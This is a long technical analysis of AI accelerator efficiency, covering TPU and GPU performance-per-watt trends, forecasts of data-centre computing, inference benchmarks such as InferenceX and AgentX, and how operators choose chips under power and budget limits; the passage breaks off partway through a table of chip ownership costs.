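Peak speed rose about 3,600-fold because rated power rose 123-fold and speed per watt rose 29.3-fold. Each of these has two parts. Ironwood's pod has 36 times as many chips as TPU v2's, and each chip has 3.4 times the rated power. The 29.3 includes a doubling from 8-bit numbers, which the earlier chips either lacked or ran no faster than 16-bit ones. Without that doubling, speed per watt rose 14.7-fold:

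3,600 ≈ 36 (more chips) × 3.4 (more power per chip) × 14.7 (more speed per watt) × 2 (shorter numbers)

A 29.3-fold gain over eight years is about 52% a year, and a 14.7-fold gain is 40%. Rated power grew by 82% a year. Together, power and efficiency raised peak performance about 2.8-fold each year, or by 178%. Jouppi and colleagues put that growth at "nearly 100%", which would have given only a 256-fold increase in eight years.

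The gains behind the yearly average differ widely between generations. Speed per watt rose 1.8-fold in a single year from TPU v2 to v3, when Google doubled the number of matrix units on each chip and raised the chip's power by only 40%. It rose only about 6% in the two years between v4 and v5p. From v5p to Ironwood it rose 5.6-fold, or 2.8-fold when both chips compute with numbers of the same bit width.

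TPU v5p was a larger advance than this 6% gain in peak speed per watt suggests. It had 2.3 times the memory bandwidth of TPU v4, three times the memory capacity and four times the on-chip memory, so Google seems to have used much of the extra power to supply the arithmetic units with data rather than to add more of them. Bandwidth per rated watt rose by 50%, and it has risen by about that much in every generation since TPU v3.

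But over the whole period, bandwidth per rated watt only tripled, growing 15% a year. Because the numbers are also half as long, the chip can fetch six times as many of them per joule, or 25% more each year. Without larger batches and better software, the efficiency of decode would have improved more slowly than the 52% a year for peak arithmetic, because decode depends mostly on memory.

All of these figures are ratings rather than measurements, but Google's emissions data provide a partial check. Without the credit for clean energy, emissions from running the chips fell about 4.1-fold per operation from TPU v4 to Ironwood. If the electricity was equally clean for both, measured performance per watt rose by the same factor in four years, or 42% a year.

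### Epoch AI's trend and AMD's target

Rahman estimates that efficiency across the whole industry also improves by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. The estimate covers the leading GPUs and TPUs and dates from October 2024, before full power figures for Blackwell were available. The most efficient chip for 16-bit arithmetic at that time was Meta's MTIA, at 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, 50% more than the H100.

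The close match with Google's 16-bit rate is partly luck, since Google's average would have been 32% a year if its series had ended with TPU v5p in 2023. A range of 30 to 40% fits both sources better than a single number.

Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI hardware on 16-bit numbers grew by 36% a year. Dividing this trend by the 40% annual growth in efficiency would not give a reliable trend in chip power, because the two must cover different sets of chips. If they covered the same chips, power draw would have fallen slightly, but the power ratings of leading chips have risen steeply. Epoch AI also estimates that raw operations per second grew by only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the improvement came from matrix circuits and shorter number formats.

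AMD has set itself a faster pace. In 2025 it promised to make its rack-scale AI systems 20 times as energy efficient by 2030 as they were in 2024, and expected to reach three times the 2024 level by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient* reports that AMD now puts its 2026 system at four times that level.

| Period | Gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
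| 2024–2030, full target | 20 times | 65% |
| 2024–2026, original plan | 3 times | 73% |
| 2024–2026, AMD's estimate | 4 times | 100% |
| 2026–2030, still needed | 5 times | 50% |

AMD's efficiency gains can now slow to 50% a year and still meet its target. But these figures are AMD's estimates, not benchmark results, and Tom's Hardware notes that measuring whole racks gives AMD a lot of freedom in how it meets the target. The total includes gains from memory, networks and software as well as arithmetic, so a rate above 40% doesn't mean AMD's chips are improving faster than other companies' chips.

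Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap that aims to make microelectronics 100 times as efficient within ten years and 1,000 times as efficient within twenty. The ten-year target would require efficiency to grow by 58% a year. The twenty-year target would require 41% a year, which means keeping up the recent pace for two decades even though voltage has stopped falling and few bits are left to remove from number formats.

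### Forecasting computing from power and efficiency

The computing capacity of a site is its power multiplied by the computation each watt yields, so the growth rates multiply as well:

growth in computing = growth in power × growth in efficiency

Epoch AI estimates that the highest power used by any single AI data centre doubles every ten months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Efficiency grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, so computing at the record site should grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

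Epoch AI separately estimates that computing capacity at the record site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, almost the same rate. The agreement is weak evidence, because most of the capacity estimates come from multiplying each site's power by the efficiency of the chips its owner usually buys.

xAI's two Colossus sites allow a better one, because xAI disclosed the types and numbers of chips there. Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed with 8-bit numbers. In February 2025 Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100 equivalents and 278 MW for computing equipment. By Epoch AI's estimates for mid-2026, Colossus 2 had 1.1 million and 946 MW. That is 62% more computing per megawatt in 16 months, or about 42% a year.

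OpenAI's growth also roughly fits the formula. According to Epoch AI, the company tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing grew about fourfold each year. These figures imply that efficiency rose about 33% a year.

The growth in power is less certain than the growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's trend rests on only six records, and in two of them the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, broke its own record. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is a factor of 1.9 to 2.7. New Carlisle held the record again in November 2026 with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The record has therefore grown by a factor of just under two each year since the first one, 237 MW in August 2024.

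The sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. In a line fitted to the projected sites, power grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, although Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. The table applies the formula to several growth rates for power, with efficiency growing by a factor of 1.4 a year in each case.

| Growth in power | Growth in computing | Time for computing to double | Computing after four years |
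|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times a year | 3.2 times a year | 7 months | about 108 times |
| 1.5 times a year | 2.1 times a year | 11 months | about 19 times |
| None | 1.4 times a year | 25 months | about 4 times |

If efficiency improves by only 30% a year, computing with no growth in power takes 32 months to double.

The last row also assumes that the site's average efficiency improves as fast as that of the newest chips, which takes regular spending on replacements. If an operator puts a fifth of its power into the newest chips each year and keeps each chip for five years, its average efficiency still grows by 40% a year, but stays at 57% of the newest chips' efficiency. An operator that replaces nothing gains efficiency only through software and better management.

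Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If those chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the electrical power needed to run each new quarter's chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4).

### What the forecast leaves out

Peak computing isn't the same as useful results. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three estimates of this progress:

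- Epoch AI finds that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8 times a year.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimate around 3 times a year.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 times a year.

If the middle figure is right, a company whose power supply stopped growing could still multiply what its training achieves by 4.2 each year, with a factor of 1.4 from better chips and 3 from better methods. Most of the gain would therefore come from methods. These estimates don't apply directly to inference, where the company would need to know how many tokens an equally good answer takes.

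The formula also leaves out utilisation, the share of a chip's peak performance that an operator uses. If a site's peak computing capacity doubles but utilisation falls from 50% to 40%, its useful output rises by only 60%.

Memory and networks matter too, especially when AI agents work through long tasks with a lot of context. Li's index at Epoch AI is meant to account for them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based on peak operations alone would have missed almost half of the 4.6-fold growth factor. These figures cover only one year, and the result depends on how the index weights memory against arithmetic.

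### Whether efficiency lowers power use

A more efficient chip uses less energy for the same work, but its owner may give it more work:

total power = work per second / work per joule

When efficiency rises by 40%, total power falls only if the amount of work grows by less than 40%. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If it is large enough to raise total energy use, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who described it for coal.

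If a site is already at its power limit and customers are waiting, the rebound is complete. The operator uses every watt it saves to do more work, so output rises and the electricity bill stays about the same.

Where power isn't scarce, lowering the electricity cost per token has a small effect on demand. A 40% gain in efficiency cuts the energy for a given job by 29%, but because chips cost about ten times as much as power, it lowers the combined cost by less than 3%. A new chip can affect demand much more by lowering the hardware cost per token, or by making a slow service fast enough to use.

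According to a National Academies summary, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, accepts that demand for AI will keep growing but argues that steady improvements in hardware and software can keep its energy use to a minimum. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the hardware. The arithmetic supports him if demand would have grown just as fast without these improvements, because running the same work on chips from five years ago would take about five times as much power.

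Total electricity use is still rising. Epoch AI finds that demand for computing has grown faster than efficiency, which improves by 40% a year. The International Energy Agency, which Patel and Singh cite, expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and expects use by AI-focused sites to triple over the same period. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, those sites would do about 16 times as much computing in 2030 as in 2025.

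In Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy*, Dan Alistarh, a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, says that energy bills roughly double when a user upgrades to newer Nvidia chips. Bills can rise even when the newer chips use less energy per token. For example, a chip that draws twice the power but does four times the work in the same time uses half as much energy per task.

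Demand appears strong enough to absorb further efficiency gains. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing for long agent tasks, with everyday users moving to smaller and cheaper models. Under those conditions, more efficient chips are likely to increase AI work and unlikely to reduce power use.

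None of this proves that efficiency gains caused the growth in power use. Better models also attract users, and companies might have built as many data centres even with less efficient chips. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to compare similar operators whose efficiency improved at different rates.

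## Comparing inference efficiency across hardware generations

The arithmetic an AI chip can do per joule has grown by roughly 40% a year, so two years of progress should about double it. Yet in 2026, analysts and companies reported that Nvidia's Vera Rubin served language models 5.4, 10 or 30 times as efficiently as Blackwell, the previous generation. All three figures come from tests on real Rubin hardware. They differ because the tests used different baselines, software, workloads and speeds.

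### Fixing the conditions

A fair comparison uses the same model, the same prompt and answer lengths, and the same number format on both systems. The tester sends each system more and more simultaneous requests, compares the two at settings with equal interactivity (tokens per second for each user), and divides by power:

throughput per megawatt = throughput per GPU / all-in power per GPU in megawatts

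In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) used this method for the first release of the benchmark now called InferenceX. In their test of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, Nvidia's H100 produced 900,000 tokens per second per megawatt, and the newer B200 produced 2.8 million, about three times as many. The B200's lead grew to seven times at around 180 tokens per second per user.

### The curve of throughput against interactivity

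Testers keep only the settings that no other setting beats on both throughput and interactivity (the speed each user gets), and call the line through them the Pareto frontier. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts output per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. If each GPU needs 2 kW all-in, a megawatt yields about 2.95 million tokens per second at the lower user speed and about 100,000 at the higher one.

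A simple model shows why the ratio between two chips changes along the curve. Suppose each decode step takes a fixed time *w* to read the weights, plus a time *c* for each of *u* users. Then

interactivity *x* = 1 / (*w* + *u* × *c*)

throughput = *u* × *x* = (1 − *w* × *x*) / *c*

Throughput falls in a straight line as interactivity rises, and reaches zero at 1/*w*, the chip's speed limit. In this hypothetical example, the old chip has a *w* of 5 milliseconds and a *c* of 0.2. The new chip halves both and draws the same power.

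| Tokens per second, each user | Old chip, all users | New chip, all users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,750 | 8,750 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 3 |
| 160 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| 190 | 250 | 5,250 | 21 |
| 250 | Impossible | 3,750 | None |

The new chip is exactly twice as fast at everything, yet its maker could truthfully advertise a 21-fold gain, because the ratio grows without limit as the old chip nears its top speed of 200. A very large advertised gain may therefore mostly reflect where the old chip's curve ends.

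A buyer can also compare the speed each user gets at the same total output. At 2,500 tokens per second in total, the old chip gives each user 100 tokens per second and the new chip gives 300.

Real curves are less regular, partly because operators change how they divide a model among GPUs. When there are few users, it is best to split every expert across all the GPUs so that none is idle. As the number of users grows, keeping whole experts on separate GPUs becomes better because it takes less communication. Patel and colleagues found that the switch starts to help at around 32 simultaneous requests for DeepSeek R1 on an eight-GPU B200 server.

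### How InferenceX works

Version 2 of InferenceX, from February 2026, covered six Nvidia GPU models and every data-centre GPU that AMD had released in the West in the previous three years. A full run used close to 1,000 GPUs. SemiAnalysis publishes the code, settings and logs so that others can repeat the tests.

The original workload consists of single requests in three sizes. Chat has about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, reasoning has 1,000 in and 8,000 out, and summarising has 8,000 in and 1,000 out. The prompts are random tokens, and the servers can't reuse work from earlier requests. Version 1 repeated the tests every night, but version 2 repeats them only when someone changes the software or settings.

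Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies including CoreWeave, Oracle and Crusoe supply the hardware, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD tune the settings for their own chips. This tuning helps each chip perform near its best, but it makes the results depend partly on how much effort the chip's maker puts in. Working with both companies also lets the rivals check each other. Shortly before the first release, AMD noticed that Nvidia's DeepSeek test included a warm-up phase, which AMD hadn't known it could use. SemiAnalysis and both companies agreed to ban warm-ups and lengthen the test.

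SemiAnalysis calculates power in these tests by adding up the rated power of every component, plus an allowance for cooling and electrical losses, rather than measuring it. Chen and colleagues planned to replace these ratings with measurements later. SemiAnalysis was still collecting those measurements in August 2026, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026).

The benchmark also checks answers, because a badly configured server can produce wrong tokens quickly. Version 2 used GSM8K for this check, a set of school mathematics problems that current models solve easily, so it could miss a small loss of quality.

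### Hopper, Blackwell and AMD in version 2

When serving DeepSeek R1 at 75 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100. At 116 tokens per second per user, the GB300 produced 100 times as many tokens as the H100 using 4-bit numbers, and the GB200 produced 98 times as many.

These ratios are per GPU, and a GB300 needs more power than an H100. An H100's share of its server's rated power is about 1.28 kW, or 1.6 kW with facility overhead (a PUE of 1.25). SemiAnalysis estimates 2.12 kW all-in for a GB300. The 100-fold gain per GPU would therefore be about 75-fold per megawatt.

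In 2024, Nvidia's Huang promised that Blackwell would deliver up to 30 times Hopper's inference performance. SemiAnalysis objected at the time that he was comparing a poor case for Hopper with a reasonable one for Blackwell. Patel and colleagues later concluded that he had promised too little, but their largest ratios also come from a speed at which Hopper does badly. Per dollar of total cost, Blackwell's advantage was 65 times at 116 tokens per second and only 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second.

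Patel and colleagues also compared two Blackwell systems, a 72-GPU GB200 rack and an eight-GPU B200 server. At 60 tokens per second per user, the rack produced almost three times as many tokens per GPU as the server, but at 130 it had almost no advantage.

Results for AMD's MI355X depended on which software features it combined. With 8-bit numbers and separate prefill and decode servers, it roughly matched the B200 when both ran SGLang, an open-source serving program. With 4-bit numbers and separate servers, it fell far behind, even though SemiAnalysis and AMD had both predicted from modelling that spreading the work over several servers would help. Patel and colleagues blame AMD's software, which handled each feature reasonably well alone but not all of them together.

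Nvidia's chips also used less energy per token on every workload, based on the benchmark's power estimates. In the first release, Blackwell's lead per megawatt over the MI355X on gpt-oss-120B was only about 20%. Chen and colleagues attribute much of that lead to the chips' power ratings, which are 1,000 watts for a B200 and 1,400 watts for an MI355X.

### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction can change an efficiency result more than a new chip does. Extra layers in the model guess the next few tokens, and the full model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and adds one token of its own. When few users share a chip, reading the weights takes most of the time, so checking a few extra tokens adds little time.

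If the model guesses *k* tokens and each has a probability *p* of being right, one pass produces on average

1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ᵏ tokens

With three guesses and a probability of 80%, that is 2.95 tokens per pass.

The gain in throughput can be much larger than threefold. Patel and colleagues report that multi-token prediction cut the cost of serving DeepSeek R1 on a GB300 rack at 150 tokens per second per user from $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens. The rack's hourly cost and rated power didn't change, so throughput per megawatt must have risen about 21-fold.

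This happens because the rack no longer has to run near its speed limit. At 2.95 tokens per pass, it needs only 51 passes per second to give each user 150 tokens per second, so each pass can take longer and serve more users. The old chip in the hypothetical example could serve about 8 users at 150 passes per second and 73 users at 51. The benefit shrinks with very large batches, because the arithmetic units are already busy and checking the guesses adds noticeable time.

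A test that uses multi-token prediction only on the new chip credits the hardware with a gain from software. Software also affected Nvidia's results with Kimi K3, a model too large for one B200 server. Until shortly before the August tests, the open-source program vLLM couldn't combine multi-token prediction with the method Nvidia used to split the model across servers. As a result, AMD's MI355X easily beat the B200, according to Quilici and colleagues.

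Artificial prompts can also distort the result, because a model's guesses may be unusually accurate or inaccurate on them. InferenceX's coding-agent test now fixes the number of accepted guesses at an average from realistic coding tasks.

### Software gains on unchanged hardware

The hardware stayed the same in the results below, except in SemiAnalysis's comparison for TileRT, which is software that runs a whole model as one continuous program. SemiAnalysis compared TileRT on a B200 with the fastest earlier result on any chip using the same number format.

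| Hardware and model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| H200, DeepSeek R1 | Four months of updates | None |
| MI355X, DeepSeek R1 | Less than two months of updates | Almost 2 times the throughput |
| B200, DeepSeek R1 | About four months of updates | 2 times the throughput at some speeds |
| GB200, DeepSeek R1 | 2025 software to July 2026 software | About 1.7 times the throughput at 200 tokens per second per user |
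| GB300, DeepSeek R1 | Multi-token prediction turned on | About 21 times the throughput at 150 tokens per second per user |
| B200, GLM-5 family | TileRT | 3 times the top speed for one user |

The GB200 figure is calculated from costs in the July article by Ibarra and colleagues. At 200 tokens per second per user, Rubin's tokens were 5 times cheaper than the GB200's with 2025 software but only about 3 times cheaper with July 2026 software.

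The H200's performance didn't improve, because its software was already close to the chip's limits. Software has the most room to improve on new models. An InferenceX article listed by SemiAnalysis reports a 100-fold improvement on DeepSeek V4 in the 26 days after its release. A hardware comparison made in the first week could have mostly reflected whose engineers had started earlier.

Software can also raise the maximum speed per user. TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user on an eight-GPU B200 server, while the previous record was 181 on a GB300 rack with 4-bit numbers. If a table marks 250 tokens per second as impossible for Blackwell, that limit may come only from the software. TileRT is a niche product, though, because each decode server handles one request at a time.

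Some measured speed gains are false because the server is returning wrong answers. A bug in SGLang put cached data in the wrong places, so the server found the right answer in only 2 of 128 long prompts, compared with all 128 after a fix. Quilici and colleagues point out that a throughput test alone would have rated the faulty version as fast.

### AgentX and long sessions

AgentX, the August 2026 version of InferenceX, replaced single prompts with recordings of coding agents at work. SemiAnalysis recorded its staff's sessions with tools such as Claude Code, removed the contents, and released 393 of the sessions. The test replays each session with placeholder text but keeps the original request lengths, pauses and reuse of earlier text. Agents start helpers called subagents in 44% of the sessions, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*.

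The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, so the prompt is about 320 times as long as the answer, compared with 8 times in the old summarising test. Most of each prompt repeats the session so far, and a server that has kept the key-value cache can skip reprocessing that part. Efficiency therefore depends heavily on how much cache fits in memory and how well the software manages it.

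A server with eight B300s (Blackwell Ultra) held caches for about 43 million tokens when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 22 million for a server with eight B200s. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both servers, so the B300 server has about twice as much left for caches. The 1.6 trillion weights, at slightly more than 4 bits each, need about 850 GB. That leaves roughly 690 GB of the B200 server's 1,536 GB and 1,450 GB of the B300 server's 2,304 GB.

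The GB300's advantage over the GB200 varies widely between tests. In February, it was only 1.1 times as fast on DeepSeek R1 with 4-bit numbers. In a later InferenceX article, SemiAnalysis reports up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on DeepSeek V4 Pro and attributes the gain to the GB300's extra memory.

Long prompts also make the wait for the first token more important. An answer of 444 tokens takes 2.8 seconds at 160 tokens per second. If the user first waits 5 seconds, the average over the whole request is only 57 tokens per second. Engineers can raise output by accepting a longer wait. One change to SGLang raised output by 141% but lengthened the median wait from 36.5 to 59 seconds, which few people would accept in a live service.

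Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes another benchmark that measures total throughput against the speed each agent receives. For each required level of service, it records the most agents a system can support. Nvidia lists three levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 30 tokens per second with a 10-second wait to 300 tokens per second with a 3-second wait. This gives a buyer a few numbers tied to real needs instead of a whole curve.

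Nvidia and AMD each led in some AgentX results. On Qwen3.5, Nvidia performed more than 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user when both used SGLang. On Kimi K3, AMD's MI355X with AMD's own software beat the GB300 rack with vLLM on performance per dollar over part of the range.

### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

The figures of 5.4 and 10 times come from the same Rubin measurements. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, ran DeepSeek R1 on an early Rubin rack in the summer of 2026. It reported 10 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB200 rack at the same interactivity. Ibarra and colleagues then got the 5.4 figure by comparing CoreWeave's Rubin data, which they had not verified, with their own Blackwell results.

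| Source | Gain per megawatt | Baseline | Workload | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarra and colleagues | About 2 times | GB300, July 2026 | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | Up to 100 |
| Ibarra and colleagues | About 4 times | GB300, July 2026 | Same | Around 200 |
| Ibarra and colleagues | 5.4 times | GB300, July 2026 | Same | 300 |
| CoreWeave | 10 times | GB200, 2025 | Same | About 150 |
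| Nvidia | Up to 30 times | GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | 160 |

Ibarra and colleagues say in their introduction that Rubin's lead over the current GB200 is 5.4 times. In their detailed comparison, however, 5.4 times is the lead over the GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, a speed the GB200 can't reach. They explain that this speed is the last, barely usable point on the GB300's curve, which inflates the ratio.

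The 10-fold gain depends on older GB200 software and the choice of speed. CoreWeave enabled the main optimisations on both racks, including 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction, but it used GB200 results from 2025 and chose the speed most favourable to Rubin. Against the same GB200 results, Rubin's lead was less than 3 times at low speeds and about 6 times at 200 tokens per second.

Rubin's specifications fit the lower figures best. Its memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second is 2.4 times Blackwell's 8, and its power rating of 1,800 watts is 1.3 times the GB300's. Bandwidth per rated watt is therefore about 1.9 times as high. Ibarra and colleagues give a bandwidth gain of 2.8 times, which matches the 22 terabytes per second in Nvidia's preliminary datasheet.

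Nvidia measured Rubin's 30-fold gain over the GB300 on AgentX at 160 tokens per second per user, a result SemiAnalysis had yet to review. On DeepSeek R1 at the same speed, Rubin's lead would be 2 to 4 times. The different model and workload, and perhaps different software, thus made the lead about ten times as large.

The GB300 may have been close to its speed limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as R1, and the median AgentX prompt for it is 88,000 tokens, about 11 times as long as in the older test. Both racks therefore have to read more data at each step, which lowers their top speeds and puts 160 closer to the GB300's limit.

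That can't explain every large gain on big models. In Nvidia's MLPerf Endpoints test, Rubin's 11-fold lead per watt on Kimi K3 came at only about 50 tokens per second per user, well below the maximum of about 215 that the GB300 reaches on that model in Nvidia's AgentX results. Part of that lead might come from less mature GB300 software, or from differences in which equipment Nvidia included when it counted power. Until someone other than Nvidia publishes full curves for both racks, a buyer can't tell how much of the 30-fold gain applies at ordinary speeds.

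### Nvidia's multiples over Hopper

Nvidia has published at least seven figures for how far the GB300 outperforms Hopper, and each is a maximum. Some of these comparisons use the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100.

| Gain | Model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Kimi K2.6 | InferenceX |
| 15 times | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX, against the H200 |
| 20 times | GLM-5.1 | InferenceX |
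| 25 times | DeepSeek V4 Pro | InferenceX |
| 40 times | DeepSeek R1 | InferenceX, 8,000 in and 1,000 out, against the H200 |
| 50 times | Not specified in the headline | InferenceX |
| 80 times | Kimi K3 | AgentX, against the H200 |

The figures of 10, 20 and 25 come from the post in which Nvidia says performance per watt can't be gamed. The figure of 50 comes from Nvidia's earlier announcement about agents that need fast responses, and those of 15, 40 and 80 come from its AgentX results. The hardware is nearly the same throughout, so most of the eightfold difference between the lowest and highest figures must come from the models, workloads, speeds and software.

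There are two figures for Blackwell's lead on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 25 times and 15 times. The larger probably comes from the older test, which used fixed lengths. If so, the lead on this model was smaller in realistic sessions.

The 80-fold gain on Kimi K3 arises partly because, as Quilici and colleagues write, neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had focused on tuning the older Hopper chip for this model. An operator who wants to run Kimi K3 today still faces that gap, but it is much smaller for one still running DeepSeek R1 at moderate speed. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues found a GB200 rack about 8 times as efficient as an H200 server at 30 tokens per second per user.

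### Comparing a new chip with a mature one

A tester can compare two generations of chips on the same date or at the same age. Ibarra and colleagues prefer the same date for anyone buying now, because the buyer will run current software on either chip. Testing each chip soon after its own launch is a better way to compare the hardware, because neither chip's software has had time to mature.

Suppose a new chip launches at 40% of its eventual speed, while the old one has reached 80%. If the new chip is already twice as fast, it will be four times as fast when it also reaches 80%. A same-date comparison therefore tends to understate the lead the new chip will have a year later. A seller who compares the new chip with the old one's launch results and presents the difference as today's gap overstates the lead.

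Rubin may need less software work than Blackwell did, because it can run Blackwell's low-level programs, while engineers had to rewrite Hopper's for Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues still expect Rubin's lead to widen as engineers tune those programs and use its new features. One feature stores each weight in about 3.1 bits, which would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 GB to 1,090 GB. Nobody has yet shown how well large models keep their accuracy in this format.

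Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, will need new low-level programs again. Its first results could therefore understate the hardware by more than Rubin's did.

### TPUs and Trainium in public tests

Public comparisons have mostly covered Nvidia and AMD. In October 2025, Chen and colleagues planned to add Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium within two months. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues still listed TPUs as coming later that year and did not include Trainium.

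SemiAnalysis has since published a preview of Google's Ironwood running Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model. Its *AI inference glossary* puts Ironwood's cost at $0.181 per million tokens, compared with $0.222 for the B200 and $0.276 for the B300. All three chips used 8-bit numbers because Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The test therefore leaves out the B200 and B300's faster 4-bit format, which a buyer could use if the answers stayed accurate enough.

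Google's Ironwood TPU could have a lower cost per token because it is cheaper to own, without producing more tokens per megawatt. Google's recent efficiency figures compare TPUs only with older TPUs. Operators short of power therefore have much less public evidence about TPUs than about GPUs, and even less about Amazon's Trainium.

### Questions to ask about a stated multiple

- Which older chip is the baseline, and how old is its software?
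- How fast does each user receive tokens, and what is the ratio at half that speed? If it falls sharply, the older chip was probably near its limit.
- Which model did the tester use, how long were the prompts, and how much earlier work could the servers reuse?
- Did both systems use the same number format and multi-token prediction, and did both pass the same accuracy test?
- How long did the slowest tenth of users wait for the first token?
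- Does the power figure cover the prefill GPUs? InferenceX normally divides output tokens by the power of the decode GPUs alone. With four prefill servers for each decode server, that makes the result five times as high as counting all of them.
- Who ran the test, and can anyone else repeat it?

The buyer also needs to know how much of its own traffic resembles the test. If each kind of work *i* now uses a share *sᵢ* of the site's power and would become *gᵢ* times as efficient, then

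overall gain = 1 / (*s*₁/*g*₁ + *s*₂/*g*₂ + …)

Suppose an operator uses 90% of its power for ordinary chat, where a new chip is twice as efficient as the old one, and 10% for a very fast service, where it is 30 times as efficient. The new chip would do the same work with 0.9/2 + 0.1/30, or about 45%, of the power, which makes it 2.2 times as efficient overall.

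## Choosing hardware under a power limit

A chip that does twice as much work per watt can still be a bad purchase if it costs three times as much. The choice depends on whether the buyer is short of power or money. A company that already uses all the power at its site needs the most output from each megawatt, but if it has spare capacity and a tight budget, output per dollar matters more.

### The buyer's problem

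Suppose an operator sells tokens at a price of *p* dollars per million and can choose among several types of chip. A chip of type *i* produces *qᵢ* million tokens an hour, costs *cᵢ* dollars an hour and needs *eᵢ* kilowatts all-in. The operator picks the number of each type, *nᵢ*, that gives the highest profit:

hourly profit = sum of *nᵢ* × (*p* × *qᵢ* − *cᵢ*)

The site's power and the operator's hourly budget limit the choice:

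sum of *nᵢ* × *eᵢ* ≤ power limit

sum of *nᵢ* × *cᵢ* ≤ budget

If power is the only limit, the best chip is the one with the highest profit per kilowatt, (*p* × *q* − *c*)/*e*. When tokens sell for much more than they cost to make, *c* hardly affects the ranking, and the best chip is the one with the highest output per watt. If money is the only limit, the best chip is the one with the highest output per dollar, *q*/*c*, whatever the price of tokens.

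These two measures are closely related:

output per dollar = output per watt / cost per watt

If all chips cost the same per watt, performance per watt and performance per dollar would rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the more efficient chip also costs more per watt.

### Two chips on 100 MW

In this invented example, chips A and B each need 2 kW all-in. Their hourly costs cover the chip, the equipment around it and electricity, but not the site, which the operator already has.

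| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost per hour | $2.40 | $1.20 |
| Tokens per dollar | 15 million | 18 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.067 | $0.056 |

Tokens cost less to make on chip B. But a 100 MW site can power 50,000 chips of either type, and each A chip makes 14.4 million more tokens an hour than a B chip. Those extra tokens cost $1.20 to make, so A earns more profit when a million tokens sell for more than $1.20/14.4, or about $0.083.

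Even if B were free, A would earn more once the price passed 2.40/14.4, or about $0.167. The table shows the full site's hourly profit.

| Price per million tokens | All A | All B | All B, if B were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.07 | $6,000 | $15,600 | $75,600 |
| $0.10 | $60,000 | $48,000 | $108,000 |
| $0.20 | $240,000 | $156,000 | $216,000 |
| $0.30 | $420,000 | $264,000 | $324,000 |

Now suppose the operator has 150 MW but can spend only $60,000 an hour. That pays for 25,000 of A, which produce 250 million tokens per second, or 50,000 of B, which produce 300 million. Neither option uses all the power, and B is the better choice at any token price.

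Between these cases, power and budget can both limit the operator at once. With 100 MW and $90,000 an hour, the operator can run 37,500 of A and leave a quarter of the power unused, or 50,000 of B and leave a third of the money unspent. A mix of 25,000 each uses all the power and money and produces 400 million tokens per second, compared with 375 million for A alone and 300 million for B alone. An operator may therefore have good reason to buy two kinds of chip even if all its work is the same.

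### What chips and electricity cost

Ownership costs for real chips differ by about as much as those of A and B. *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* lists SemiAnalysis' July 2026 estimates for a very large cloud company that owns its hardware. The Rubin estimate comes from Ibarra and colleagues, who put the GB300 slightly higher, at $2.36.

| Chip | Ownership cost per hour | Relative to H100 |
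|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | $0.95 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H100 | $1.17 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 1.3 |
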